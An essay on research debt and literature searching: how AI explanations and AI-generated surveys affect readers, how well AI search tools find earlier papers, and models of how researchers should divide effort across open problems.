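A reader of *Call For Distillers* asked when language models would be able to distil research. Anyone can now ask a model to explain a difficult step in a paper, which reduces the reader's effort without extra work by the author. If a model cut each reader's time in the earlier example from five hours to three, the total would fall from 1,020 hours to 620. The carefully written version would still take less time overall, at 460 hours, but someone would have to write it.

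Those savings are hypothetical, and the evidence on how well AI explanations work is mixed. *A Human-in-the-Loop Corpus for LLM-Based Simplification of Scientific Summaries* (2026) reports that readers from several scientific fields generally preferred summaries simplified by GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, to the expert-written originals. These readers also found awkward phrasing and some loss of technical precision. Readers from outside the field may not notice everything a simpler version leaves out, so their preference doesn't show that they understood the research better.

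*Not too long do read* (2025) compared very short summaries by AI models with ones by researchers, using formulas that estimate the level of schooling a text requires. The AI summaries scored as harder to read than the researchers' summaries and even the papers' abstracts. But such formulas mostly count long words and long sentences, and don't measure how good an explanation is. Newer models may also do better. A more useful experiment would test whether readers could apply a result after reading each kind of explanation.

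Tao finds that mathematical texts by current AI tools are nearly perfect in grammar and formatting, but often give too much space to trivial steps and too little to the most original ones. They also tend not to explain how a result relates to earlier work. Even a well-written AI proof can lack the signs of difficulty that human authors often leave, such as an apology or an unusually careful lemma, which show readers where to slow down. Jean Bourgain's papers frustrated Tao as a young mathematician, but he came to understand Bourgain's way of thinking by struggling through them. The number theorist Andrew Granville similarly told Quanta Magazine (2025) that understanding comes from "getting your hands dirty".

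Tao separates the useful difficulty of a hard step from the useless difficulty of typos and disorganised writing. His view is therefore compatible with that of Olah and Carter, who think most of the struggle to learn a field is unnecessary. A good distillation removes the useless difficulty and draws attention to the hard steps.

AI systems also create research debt. CNA's *From solving to ‘digesting’*, a November 2026 commentary by the mathematician David Manderscheid, says human mathematicians can't understand most of the more than 700 papers OpenAI released that autumn. In *Slopocalypse*, Peter Woit complains that the collection was so disorganised that finding anything would take forever. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is about 17 million lines of computer code, too much for any human to digest, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new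 results*.

The mathematician Daniel Litt takes this to an extreme in a thought experiment reported in Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*. He imagines a library of every possible proof, written by superintelligent AIs. Mathematicians would still have to understand the theorems, even though all of them would already be proved.

AI explanations could also make shared confusion harder to notice. If fifty people privately ask a model about the same step instead of posting on a forum, nobody sees that they share the question or learns that the original explanation needs work. Several AI models cannot replace the specialists in the test, because the models have learned from much of the same text and may repeat the same misreading.

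### When another explanation makes things worse

A mistake in a popular explanation can persist because few readers go back to the original, and those who learn from the explanation may teach the mistake to others. The 2022 guide to interpretability that credited the wrong paper with activation patching was easy to correct, because its author was still active and willing to change it. A mistake about how a method works would be harder to notice. A distillation is safer if a specialist has checked it and its author notes where experts disagree and keeps correcting it.

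More explanations also mean more to read. If a result has twelve explanations and a reader spends 15 minutes on each to decide which to trust, that takes three hours, as much time as the good explanation saved in the earlier example.

Survey papers are meant to reduce this burden but have begun to add to it. Lin, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Stop DDoS Attacking the Research Community with AI-Generated Survey Papers*, examined 10,063 computer science surveys from 2020 to 2024 and found that the number rose every year. They also found more than five reviews of the same new software standard in about a month. Among ten recent surveys on one machine learning topic, any two shared about 60 to 70% of their references on average. Lin and colleagues think this may be a sign that the authors relied on the same AI-generated material, although surveys of one topic ought to cite many of the same papers.

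They also warn that surveys which don't mention open questions can make students think there is nothing left to discover. These students would mistake a gap in the field's knowledge for a settled question, which is the opposite of the mistake that curiosity encourages.

Elazar and Antoniak (2026), in *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?*, estimate that the AI-generated share of computer science review papers on arXiv rose from 12.9% in 2023 to 28.2% in 2025. Another detector showed a rise from 7.4% to 43.3%, so the size of the increase is uncertain. In October 2025 arXiv announced that it would accept computer science reviews and position papers only after a journal or conference had accepted them. HKUST Library's *GenAI & LLMs in Scholarly Publications* quotes arXiv's explanation that AI had made papers "fast and easy to write". The restriction may miss most AI-generated papers, since Elazar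 and Antoniak estimate that those of other kinds are almost six times as numerous as reviews. It could also delay careful reviews by people who know the subject.

Wikis avoid some of this because contributors improve one page instead of publishing a new article each time. Lin and colleagues propose something similar for surveys, with AI tools adding new papers and experts checking the changes. Contributors to a shared page get even less individual credit than people who write distillations, which may be why so many people write a new explanation rather than correct an old one.

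## Searching the literature: what researchers do and what they owe

Before writing a new explanation or running a new experiment, a researcher can check whether somebody else already has. People in AI alignment disagree about how hard she has to look, partly because they mean different things by "you should have searched." They may mean that she should have searched before she started, that she should have searched before she called her result new, or that she should have credited the earlier work once someone told her about it.

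### Three duties

Of a researcher's duties to search the literature, the duty to search before starting is the weakest. A researcher who skips this search mainly risks her own time, so it makes sense only if it is likely to save more time than it takes. Someone who spends an afternoon on a puzzle for practice doesn't owe anybody a search. The duty is stronger when others stand to lose, such as a funder who pays for six months of work or patients who volunteer for a trial.

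A researcher has a stronger duty to search the literature when she claims novelty, because readers rely on the claim. If she writes "Nobody has shown this before" without having looked, she has little evidence for it. She can avoid the duty by claiming less, as Olah did when he asked readers for earlier references to his distinction between two kinds of neural code. "We know of no earlier work" can be true even if she never searched, but most readers will assume she did, so she should say where she looked and which search terms she used.

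A researcher's strongest duty to earlier work is to credit it once she knows of it, because this takes a few minutes and she can no longer plead ignorance. The duty also applies to people who pass the idea on. A well-known LessWrong post described strings of text that make language models behave strangely. A reader who digs through the post can find references to earlier work on such strings, but people who discuss the phenomenon sometimes leave them out.

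### What four fields expect

Medicine has the strictest rules about searching the literature before starting a study. Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Research expects applicants for new studies to have drawn on a review of the existing evidence. Since 2005 *The Lancet* has asked researchers reporting a trial to relate their results to a systematic review of earlier trials. Such a review often takes a team a year, so these rules are expensive for researchers and funders. Without them, patients may not receive a treatment that earlier trials had already shown to work.

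Machine learning conferences have rules about what a finished paper must cite. ICLR tells authors submitting to its 2027 conference to cite all related work, including their own. Conferences have usually made an exception for concurrent work, meaning papers that appeared in the few months before the deadline. Reviewers don't hold these against a submission, since the authors had little time to respond to them. The cutoff varies by conference and year. NeurIPS (2026), another large machine learning conference, also has a rule for related work that isn't public yet. If authors need to cite their own paper while it is under review there, NeurIPS tells them to describe it as concurrent work by anonymous authors and attach a copy.

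Under these rules, unpaid reviewers do much of the searching that authors skip. ICLR lets other people help. From 29 October to 11 November 2026, anyone with an account could comment publicly on a submission under their own name, and the authors could revise it. Although the authors had already done the work by then, a reader who knew of an earlier paper could point it out about a month before the decisions, which are due on 9 December.

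Mathematicians rely more on asking specialists. Someone who suspects that a lemma is already known may email an expert or post on MathOverflow, where users can often answer. Asking can uncover a folk theorem that no search would find, and it usually takes the specialist only a few minutes. But a mathematician who doesn't know whom to ask may not hear about the earlier result until a referee rejects the paper.

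On the alignment forums, authors often post first and rely on readers to mention any earlier work. This arrangement takes the least effort for authors, and it is the one that people argue about most.

### Searching or thinking

The critic who complained that alignment papers ignore formal argumentation and social choice theory asks only that authors quickly browse for closely related work, at least by similar keywords, and skim enough of it to learn what its authors claim. Researchers don't need to read the textbook unless they work deeply on the subject.

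An alignment researcher took a different view in reply to the general complaint that people on LessWrong reinvent ideas. The researcher argued that trying to understand earlier thinkers takes time away from trying to work out the answer, and that it would be "nuts" to require people to finish all the possible reading before they start thinking. This researcher often starts by thinking and assumes the result is probably a reinvention. If someone then mentions the earlier work in a comment, the researcher is delighted and doesn't think anything went wrong.

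The two views are closer than they sound, since a quick browse is much less than reading everything. They conflict only over whether it is all right to skip the search entirely. Skipping it seems fine for a post that took a day to write and doesn't claim to be new, but after six months of work, a helpful comment comes too late to save the author any time.

Relying on comments also works better for authors with more readers. Suppose a post repeats an old result, each reader has a one in 200 chance of knowing the older work, and half of those who know it would comment. The author then has a 39% chance of hearing about it with 200 readers, but only a 5% chance with 20. An established researcher with a large audience can reasonably expect corrections, but a newcomer with few readers who gets no comments has learned almost nothing about whether the idea is new.

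Repeated work also takes up readers' time. If each of the 200 readers spends 15 minutes on the post, that is 50 hours in total. Suppose half of such posts repeat earlier work, and a two-hour search would find that work 40% of the time. If authors who found it posted a link instead, each search would save readers ten hours on average. This estimate is too high, because some readers will learn more from the new version. One person in the same discussion pointed out that old ideas often come back better explained and more widely applicable.

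An author can get most of the benefit of comments by posting the question before doing the work. The same readers can then say whether anyone has answered it while the information is still useful. But this reveals the idea early, which may put off authors who worry that a competitor will take it.

### Why searches miss answers that exist

Vocabulary is a common obstacle to searching the literature. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) notes that molecular biologists, doctors and chemists may describe the same concept differently, that one term can have unrelated meanings in different fields, and that terms change over time.

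LessWrong users, for example, talk about "conservation of expected evidence". Suppose someone thinks there is a 40% chance that a model is hiding a goal, and is about to run a test that is equally likely to come out positive or negative. If a positive result would raise the estimate to 60%, a negative one has to lower it to 20%, because the average of the two must equal the present estimate:

0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 20% = 40%

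Statisticians know this as a consequence of the law of iterated expectations. A search for either name can miss work written under the other. One forum user proposed a public list that would match the community's terms with academic ones and cite papers for each. Others objected that some of the proposed matches were loose, or that giving an idea a new name isn't the same as reinventing it. Both objections matter for assigning credit, but even a loose match gives a searcher a term to search for.

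Academic databases mostly list papers, so they miss some answers posted on forums. The collections that researchers use to build and test AI search tools also consist mostly of papers. *ScholarQuest* uses a collection that contains only arXiv papers, and Yang and colleagues leave forum search to later work. Someone with an alignment question therefore has to search LessWrong and the Alignment Forum separately.

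A literature search can't find an answer that its discoverer never wrote down. NeurIPS now lets authors label a submission as a negative result, which gives people a reason to write up some failures. But it warns that it expects to hold these papers to a high standard, so most failed experiments will probably remain unpublished, and researchers can learn about them only by asking the people who ran them.

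### A search procedure

Each of these obstacles calls for a different remedy, so a reasonable search has several steps:

1. Restate the question without jargon.
2. Search for the method and the application separately, in papers and on the forums.
3. Take the closest papers and follow their citations both ways, to the work they cite and the later work that cites them.
4. Ask two specialists who don't work together.

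*ScholarQuest* compiled its lists of relevant papers in a similar way. It used several versions of each query, including one about the method, one about the task and one with different terminology, then followed the references and later citations of the best results.

The question "Does AI safety via debate lead to the truth?" illustrates the procedure. In debate, two AI systems argue about a question and a less knowledgeable person judges them.

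Without jargon, the question is whether a judge will reach the right answer when two advocates who know more than the judge argue for opposite sides. This could also be a question about law courts, so people outside AI may have studied it.

Searching for the application, with words such as "language models", "debate" and "judge", leads to alignment papers, but searching for the method, with words such as "competing advocates" and "uninformed judge", should lead to work by economists, who call such situations persuasion games. In 1986 Paul Milgrom and John Roberts studied what happens when advocates can withhold facts but can't lie. If the advocates' interests are sufficiently opposed, even a naive judge can reach the right decision, because whenever the judge is about to decide wrongly, one of the advocates would prefer the right decision and can get it by revealing the facts.

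A researcher can find experiments on AI debate by following citations forward from the 2018 paper that proposed it. In one from 2024, debates between language models helped judges answer questions about a story they hadn't read. Following citations backward does not lead to formal argumentation, which the 2018 paper never mentions. Someone who only followed citations from that paper might never have left the alignment literature, which is why the jargon-free search comes first.

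Last, the researcher could write to someone who runs debate experiments and to an economist who studies persuasion. She should ask each whether anyone has answered the question, what they would call it, and whether they know of anyone who tried and failed. A specialist's name for the problem may be a better search term than hers, and a failed attempt may be unpublished.

The 1986 result covers judges who can trust every fact they hear, and the 2018 paper has a theoretical result for ideal debaters. The search leaves her with a narrower question: when will trained models that can mislead still bring a judge to the truth, if the judge can't check every claim? A few experiments have begun to answer it. The first three steps might take her a day or two, and she would start her project with a better question.

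### How much AI search tools find

AI tools can now do much of this work, and several recent tests measure how well. Ding, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Inspire*, gave AI agents a task close to that of a researcher with a new question. They took 476 computer science papers and removed the solution from the description of each problem. The agents then had to find important earlier papers that each solution had built on, using only literature from at least three months before the paper appeared.

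Other tests gave the system a clearer target. *ScholarQuest* asked for every paper that matched a query. *TaxoBench* (2026) compared the papers that agents found with those that experts had cited. *Where Scientific Search Agents Fail* (2026) asked for one particular paper. Elicit, a company that makes a search tool for researchers, tested its own product on biomedical questions.

| Test | What the system had to find | Result |
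|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues | Up to ten papers that a hidden solution built on | 21.5% of them for the best agent |
| *ScholarQuest* | All papers that match a query | 31.2% in the best system's first 100 results |
| *TaxoBench* | Papers that experts cited | 20.9% for the best agent, and at most 25.1% in a later test of newer ones |
| *Where Scientific Search Agents Fail* | One particular paper | In the first 20 results for 62% of questions |
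| Elicit | Papers that experts used for an answer | 60.3% in the first 50 results |

The percentages aren't directly comparable, because finding one paper is easier than finding a whole set. The best agent in Ding and colleagues' test, Claude Opus 5, found at least one of the important papers for 72.3% of the problems. The 62% for finding one particular paper is generous, because the researchers made sure the collection contained the targets. Elicit's figure comes from the company's own test, in which the next-best system found 47.4%.

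Ding and colleagues also recorded where the agents lost papers. The largest loss came at the beginning, when the agents' searches never brought up the papers at all. Depending on the model, the searches found none of the important papers for 17% to 56% of the problems. Better queries apparently matter more than additional ones. Gemini 3.5 Flash made about 35 searches and other requests per problem and found 12% of the papers, while Opus 5 made about 21 and found nearly twice as many.

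Some of the missing papers may not have mattered. *Rethinking Literature Search Evaluation* (2026) argues that human citation lists are a poor standard of correctness, partly because people tend to cite authors close to them in the co-author network. An agent scored against such a list gets no credit for finding an equally useful paper by a more distant author if the list omits it.

In the *ScholarQuest* test, Google Scholar's first 100 results included only 8.2% of the relevant papers. The test used a single query, whereas a person would look at the results and try other words, and so might find more.

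Using more than one tool also helps. When Yang and colleagues gave three AI tools the same detailed descriptions of research ideas, any two tools shared about 30% of their top five papers. For vague descriptions, the overlap fell to between 6% and 16%. A second tool will therefore return mostly different papers, although some will be irrelevant.

Keyword search is also still useful. In *SAGE*, Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared search methods for AI agents looking for scientific papers. A standard keyword method did about 30% better than methods based on language models, because the agent wrote its queries as lists of keywords.

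FutureHouse, an organisation that builds AI systems for scientists, offers an agent called Owl (formerly HasAnyone) to answer the question "Has anyone done X before?" FutureHouse says that Owl beats the major AI search models on accuracy and on precision, the share of returned papers that are relevant. But when a tool finds no earlier work on X, the researcher needs to know its recall, the share of relevant papers that it finds, because a tool can return five relevant papers and miss the one that answers her question.

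### Copied ideas that nobody noticed

AI systems can also propose research ideas, but some of these ideas are taken from earlier work. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, asked 13 experts to look for the sources of 50 research proposals and papers written by AI. The experts concluded that 12 of the 50 (24%) had copied a method from earlier work or borrowed much of it without credit, and the original researchers agreed. The total rises to 18 if it includes cases where Gupta and Pruthi couldn't reach the original researchers for confirmation.

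One proposal described a "resonance graph" where the original paper had a "weighted adjacency matrix", and each part of its method matched a part of that paper. Expert reviewers in an earlier study had read the proposal without noticing the match. They were judging its novelty and feasibility, whereas Gupta and Pruthi told their experts to assume that the ideas were copies and look for the source. This instruction may have made the experts too suspicious, and in four cases the original authors lowered the experts' scores considerably. But it also made the experts search, and a researcher can do the same with her own idea by assuming that somebody has already published it.

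The software that wrote most of these proposals already checked its ideas for copying but discarded only about 1% of them. Gupta and Pruthi had a model disguise 480 published papers as new proposals to find out why such checks fail. The models they tested were fairly good at comparing a proposal with its source but often failed to find the source themselves. GPT-4o recognised the copying 89% of the time when given both papers, but only 68.5% of the time when it had to find the source through an academic search engine. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the rate fell from 88.8% to 51.3%.

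These were 2024 models, and newer systems may copy less. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared proposals by agents running on DeepSeek-V4-Flash with papers that people wrote in 2026. The AI proposals repeated earlier literature less often than the human papers, especially in their methods and research plans. But the study counted any resemblance to earlier work, and people often reuse a method and cite its source, so the result doesn't show that the AI systems would give credit for the ideas they reused.

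Literature checks sometimes catch ideas that have already been published. *ResearchStudio-Idea* (2026) describes an AI system that proposed a theorem about a statistical method called Sticky Track-and-Stop, found a 2025 paper with the same result, and abandoned the idea. This was an easy case because the system's starting topic was almost word for word the 2025 paper's title.

Newer checks are very good at detecting a copied idea when given the source. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?*, disguised 95 recent papers as 380 proposals and placed each source among up to 19 similar papers. Their own check caught 97% of the copies and wrongly rejected only 1.5% of another 400 ideas that were new at the time and that researchers later pursued. But the test didn't involve searching the whole literature. If a search tool found the right paper 60% of the time, the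 two together would catch about 58% of the copies.

Some of the older checks caught every copy only because they rejected so many ideas. One rejected 96% of the ideas that researchers later pursued, and another rejected 52%. Anyone who trusted either would abandon many good projects.

An AI model's opinion of whether an idea is new can also depend on how someone asks. In *Old Ideas, Novel Problems*, Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues (2026) had six models decide which of two research ideas was more novel. Telling a model that reviewers had found only one of the ideas novel, without saying which, could change its answer for more than half of the pairs. Giving the models summaries of five related papers helped little. A researcher will learn more by asking for the closest earlier paper and comparing it with her idea herself.

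She should make that comparison one part at a time, because a project can include an old idea, with credit, and still be worth doing. To test this, Liu and colleagues added one published contribution to each of 100 new proposals. Their check, which compares each claim separately, kept 91 of the proposals, while the strongest existing check kept 76.

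## The case for checking one's interest against the field's gaps

A researcher who compares an idea with earlier work one part at a time can often tell within a few days how much of it is new. The argument that she should do this before she commits to a project has five premises:

1. Her curiosity tracks gaps in her own knowledge.
2. These are often not gaps in the field's knowledge.
3. She wants the field to progress, and time is limited.
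4. She can find out at modest cost whether the field shares a gap.
5. She can redirect her interest according to what she finds.

Experiments with trivia questions reasonably support the first premise. The second holds for most beginners but much less for specialists in their own area. The other three are easier to dispute. A more serious objection, to the conclusion itself, is that an accepted answer that puzzles someone may be wrong.

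### Wanting to understand for oneself

Not everyone who works on a question is trying to advance a field. In *“Science” as Curiosity-Stopper*, Yudkowsky (2007) imagines conjuring a light to read by on a train. When people ask how he does it, he says "Science!" and they lose interest, although they still can't tell whether the light will brighten or fade. He argues that calling something scientifically explicable only means that someone else can explain it, and he sees no reason for that to make anyone less curious about a light bulb or about how the brain raises a hand.

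Yudkowsky assumes that people lose interest when they hear that someone else knows the answer. The little experimental evidence available doesn't support this, since people who heard that someone else knew became, if anything, more curious. But his view of how people should feel doesn't depend on this assumption.

*Joy in Discovery* (Yudkowsky, 2008) starts with a story about a physicist who tells his girlfriend, as she admires the stars, that he is the only man in the world who knows why they shine. Yudkowsky considers three explanations for the thrill of discovery. A long struggle with a problem may bring a deeper understanding than reading the answer would. People may also overvalue whatever took them a lot of effort, or they may just enjoy beating everyone else. He concludes that mystery must be personal, because somewhere in a large enough universe someone already knows the answer to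 any question that has one. A reader replied that it matters whether the person who knows can tell you.

Both essays make an exception for researchers who want to be useful. In the first, Yudkowsky accepts that when knowledge serves a practical purpose, such as new technology, it matters whether someone nearby already has it. In the second, he says that a civilisation can learn a given thing for the first time only once. So he defends the person who wants to understand, but doesn't dispute that someone who wants the field to progress should care what the field knows. Most alignment researchers probably want both understanding and progress. If they also expect dangerous AI systems within a few years, they have a strong reason to put the field's needs first during working hours.

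Someone who only wants to understand may still gain from checking whether the field has already answered her question, since a good paper may explain more than she would work out alone. She can still try to answer the question herself before she reads the paper.

The essays also suggest that checking can go wrong when "That's known" stops a person's curiosity, as "Science!" can. A newcomer who finds the title of a paper that answers her question, and reads no further, has learned that the field has no gap there, but she still doesn't know the answer. If her work depends on the answer, she has to read the paper.

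### Lists of open problems

A newcomer might hope to avoid most of the searching by choosing from a list of problems that experts consider open. Alignment has several such lists. The 2025 review *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* covers problems with the field's methods, their application, and the field's place in society. Funders' grants are another kind of list. The 60 projects that the UK's AI Security Institute supported in its first round indicate which questions its reviewers thought were open and worth paying for.

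Such lists may include questions that have already been answered, as the Erdős list did. A review in a fast-moving field also goes out of date as people keep solving the problems it describes.

Public lists also leave out open questions. The institute turned down most of the applications it received, and some of those presumably contained good questions that didn't fit its priorities or that the applicants described badly. The applications also didn't include questions that nobody had thought of. People who compile public lists also can't know what AI companies have found but not published.

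Even so, a listed problem is usually a much safer choice than a newcomer's own puzzle. If one entry in ten were closed, a problem from the list would have a 90% chance of being open, compared with 18% in the earlier model for a question that puzzles someone who knows half of the field's answers. A question's absence from the list is much weaker evidence that it has been answered, because it may also mean that nobody cares about the question or that nobody has thought of it. A newcomer can't tell which without searching.

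A researcher can also use a list of grants to see who has started work on her question. If a team has just received two years of funding to study it, she would do better to write to them than to compete with them without knowing it.

### Whether interest follows choice

The argument seems to ask people to become interested in whatever the field lacks, and it is doubtful that they can. One reader of *Joy in Discovery* questioned whether people motivated by status can simply declare that they care about puzzles instead. Another thought that sustained effort might change someone's motives, but only if some deeper motive made the effort worthwhile. A third admitted to being driven by status and expected to get much less done without it.

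These are opinions, and they concern motives for doing research more than interest in a particular topic. The experiments on curiosity are slightly more relevant, because some of them did make people more curious. But the experimenters did this by changing what people believed, and none of the participants were trying to become curious about a question because it would be useful.

A researcher can choose what to read and whom to talk to. If Loewenstein was right that curiosity grows once people know enough about a subject to notice what they don't know, a few weeks of reading about a neglected problem might make her curious about it. This prediction comes from studies of much smaller questions, and it could fail for a problem she finds dull.

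The argument also works with a weaker fifth premise. Most researchers are curious about many questions, so they can use the check to choose among interests they already have, without acquiring a new one. If someone is curious about ten questions and each has an independent 18% chance of being open, the chance that at least one is open is 86%.

The comparison can also include the effect of interest on how well people work. Suppose a researcher's own question has an 18% chance of being open, a listed question has a 90% chance, and the two matter equally. She would have to be five times as productive on her own question to make it the better choice, which is a large effect to expect from enthusiasm. If a reasonably good search then finds no answer, the chance that her question is open rises to 53%. Being 1.7 times as productive would then be enough, so she can give her curiosity much more weight.

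### When the accepted answer is wrong

A researcher who has read the accepted answer to a question and still can't see why it is right has probably misunderstood something. But if the answer is wrong, she has noticed a gap that no list of open questions includes, because everyone who might have listed it thinks the question is settled. If she checks her interest by asking whether the field considers the question settled, she will learn that it does and drop a question she could have helped answer.

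Newcomers have the most to lose from deferring to specialists. They may be more likely to notice the weak step in an argument because they haven't grown used to it, but they are less likely to maintain their doubts when a specialist disagrees. Each newcomer who gives in makes the consensus look stronger, since the next person to ask will hear that nobody has raised any doubts.

In the eighteenth century, chemists explained burning by phlogiston, a substance that combustible things supposedly contained and gave off as they burned. They thought that metals also lost phlogiston when strong heating turned them to powder. According to Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, the theory was dead by 1804, though almost every chemist in Europe had favoured it thirty years earlier.

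Metals were thought to lose phlogiston when they turned to powder, yet they became heavier. Chemists had ways of explaining this. Some suggested that phlogiston made things lighter, so losing it added weight. Antoine Lavoisier was not satisfied. In 1774 he reported heating tin in a sealed glass vessel. The vessel and its contents weighed the same afterwards, so nothing had entered through the glass. When he opened it, air rushed in and the total weight rose by about as much as the tin had gained, so the metal had taken something out of the air.

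A chemist who asked in 1770 whether anyone could explain burning would have been told that the question was settled. Lavoisier still made progress on it, and he drew on earlier work to do so. A book he published in 1774 begins with a long history of other people's experiments on gases. By reading about these experiments, he could accept what others had observed without accepting what they had concluded. A better search might have helped him even more. In 1630 the French doctor Jean Rey had argued that tin gains weight when heated because air attaches to the metal, but hardly anyone remembered his book.

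So although the objection is a good argument against deferring to the field, it gives a researcher little reason to ignore what the field has said. If she suspects an error, she has to read the accepted argument closely to show which step fails.

A check can strengthen her case, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that 2% of the accepted answers she studies are wrong, and that she would be puzzled by 80% of the wrong ones and 20% of the right ones. When an answer puzzles her, the chance that it is wrong is then about 8%. She takes her difficulty to a specialist, who can clear up nine misunderstandings out of ten. If she is still puzzled afterward, the chance rises to 45%, which is high enough to justify a good deal of work.

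This assumes that the specialist never talks her out of a real error. If that happens with half the real errors she finds, the chance falls to 29%, and the field misses those errors. She can protect herself by checking whether she can now go through the argument on her own and see why each step holds. If she can, the specialist has removed a misunderstanding. If she can only report that experts accept the answer, she still lacks a reason for it and should keep the question open.

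### Spreading researchers across problems

A choice that is sensible for one researcher may be bad for a field if everybody makes it. *Research Motivations and “The Division of Cognitive Labor”* quotes an imaginary episode by Kitcher in which the evidence favours phlogiston by 0.51 to 0.49 until noon on 23 April 1787, when an experiment by Lavoisier reverses the figures. All rational chemists believe in phlogiston before noon, and shortly after the news spreads they all follow Lavoisier. If they also work only on the theory they believe, nobody explores the other, which has a 49% chance of being right.

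Kitcher and another philosopher, Michael Strevens, modelled the choice of projects as a problem of dividing a limited number of scientists among them. Weisberg (2010) explains in *New Approaches to the Division of Cognitive Labor* that each project in their approach has a success function, which gives its chance of success for any number of people working on it. Each extra person usually adds less to that chance than the one before. A scientist who knows these functions, and how many people each project already has, can work out how much she would improve a project's chance of success by joining it.

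For example, suppose that ten researchers can try either of two methods for solving a problem, and that n people on a method succeed with probability

c × (1 − 0.7ⁿ)

where c is 0.6 for the better method and 0.3 for the worse one. If all ten use the better method, the chance of a solution is 58%. If seven use it and three use the other, the chance that at least one method works is 64%, which is the best they can do. But a researcher who always joins the method most likely to succeed will choose the better one, and if all ten reason in this way, nobody tries the other.

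Selfish researchers may do better. Suppose all the credit goes to whoever solves the problem first, and everyone using a method has an equal chance of being first with it. If all ten researchers use the better method, each has about a 6% chance of winning the credit, while one who switches to the neglected method has a 9% chance. Researchers will keep switching until eight use the better method and two use the other, which gives a 63% chance of a solution. This calculation ignores the possibility that both methods work. Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, argues that science rewards only the first discoverer because the rule helps distribute researchers efficiently in this way.

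The result depends on everybody knowing what everybody else is doing. In his research summary *Division of Cognitive Labor*, Weisberg reports that when he and Ryan Muldoon slightly weakened two of the main assumptions, the model behaved quite differently. A researcher who doesn't know that eight people are already using a method can't be deterred by their number. This is another reason to check how many people are working on a question, as well as whether anyone has answered it.

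### Followers and mavericks

Weisberg and Muldoon (2009), in *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, built a model in which scientists know much less. They represented a research topic as a grid of 10,201 squares. Each square stands for one approach, a particular combination of question, method and background theory. Most approaches yield nothing of interest, but the significant ones form two hills. Scientists start on the flat ground and can learn how significant an approach is only by trying it or seeing what others have found nearby.

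The simulated scientists came in three types. Controls ignored everyone else, kept going while their results improved, and turned back when their results got worse. Followers looked at the neighbouring approaches and preferred ones somebody had already tried with better results. Mavericks also looked at the neighbouring approaches but preferred ones nobody had tried.

| Type of scientist | How often ten of them found both peaks | Average time when they did | Significant approaches that 400 of them explored |
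|---|---|---|---|
| Controls | 95% | 6,075 rounds | 24% after 500 rounds |
| Followers | Never | None did | 17% after 1,000 rounds |
| Mavericks | 99% | 80 rounds | 90% after 200 rounds |

Followers and mavericks have the same information about earlier work, so their results differ because of how they use it. Followers did worse than people who knew nothing about one another, because many of them followed each other in circles. When Weisberg and Muldoon added ten mavericks to 400 followers, the share of significant approaches explored rose from 17% to 28%, partly because the mavericks opened up routes that followers then took. This supports checking earlier work to find what others have left undone, but counts against checking it to join them.

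The numbers shouldn't be taken as estimates for any real field, as Weisberg and Muldoon say. In the model, every visit to an approach takes one round, whether the scientist reads about it or runs the experiment, and whether or not someone has been there before. The model therefore leaves out the time wasted on rediscovery. It also leaves out the extra cost of unusual research, which Weisberg and Muldoon later give as their reason for thinking that a field needs only a few mavericks.

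Other philosophers have disputed the results. Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson found errors in the argument and showed that deliberately seeking new approaches need not be the best strategy. They also doubt that scientists gain much by learning from one another when a problem is complex. Thoma (2015), in *The epistemic division of labor revisited*, observes that Weisberg and Muldoon's model implies that everybody should be a maverick, and attributes this to implausible assumptions. In her alternative model, a mixture of the two types does help, although not under all conditions. *Scientific discovery in a model-centric framework* uses a different kind of model, which also supports variety. In it, communities dominated by one research strategy tended to do badly on at least one measure, such as how often their results could be reproduced.

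### What biomedical researchers choose

In their 2015 paper *Choosing experiments to accelerate collective discovery*, Rzhetsky, Foster and colleagues compared scientists' actual choices of experiments with more efficient ones. They used millions of biomedical articles to build a network of molecules, linking any two that appear in the same article. A study that links two molecules for the first time counts as a discovery. According to the science writer Ball, they measured efficiency by how many experiments it took to find a given share of the links known today.

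Researchers mostly chose well-studied molecules and others close to them in the network, and this preference grew stronger between 1976 and 2010. The team then tested thousands of other strategies on a supercomputer. According to UChicago Medicine's *Scientific research is conservative but could be accelerated, analysis finds* (2015), in the efficient ones this preference weakened over time. Staying close to well-known molecules works in a new field because many nearby links are still missing, but as the field matures, people should take more risks and look further away. Some of the same researchers wrote in *Social Connection Induces Cultural Contraction* (2018) that scientists had clustered around popular topics where the rate of publishable discovery was lower.

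A related study, *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies* (Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans, 2013), offers an explanation. Riskier research earned higher rewards on average, but not enough to make up for the risk. A young scientist who needs to publish steadily therefore has good reason to stay near familiar molecules, even though the field would learn more if some people didn't. Prizewinners made unusual links more often, but this is weak evidence that taking risks is worthwhile, because people whose risks failed don't win prizes for them.

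UChicago Medicine also reports that studies of known links were six times as common as studies that created new ones. Studies of known links don't necessarily repeat finished work. Ball points out that working out how a known drug acts can be very useful, even though it adds no link to the network. The measure of efficiency is also limited, because it counts only links that somebody eventually found. But the general finding is relevant to alignment. Researchers can all be well informed about their field and still concentrate on the part that is already best understood.

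Ball reports that discovery would also be more efficient if scientists published their failures.

### When everyone reads the same list

A shared list of open problems can itself cause crowding. Suppose that 60 newcomers read a list of 60 problems and each independently picks one at random. On average, about 22 problems will get nobody. If half of the newcomers instead choose from the six problems that look most important, and the other half from the remaining 54, about 31 will get nobody and each of the top six will get about five people. All 60 newcomers have correctly checked that their problem is unsolved, but the list doesn't show them which problems other people have recently started working on.

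Some of this crowding is useful, since several attempts at a hard problem make a solution more likely. It is harder to defend when the five people don't know about one another and all try the same method.

People who rely on the same sources may come to make the same mistakes. Weisberg describes simulations by Kevin Zollman in which ten scientists tried to work out which of two hypotheses was true, using their own results and those of their contacts. When groups in which everyone saw all the results reached the truth, they did so about five times as fast as groups in which each scientist heard from only two neighbours. But the less connected groups reached it more often, because a few misleading early results were less likely to persuade everyone.

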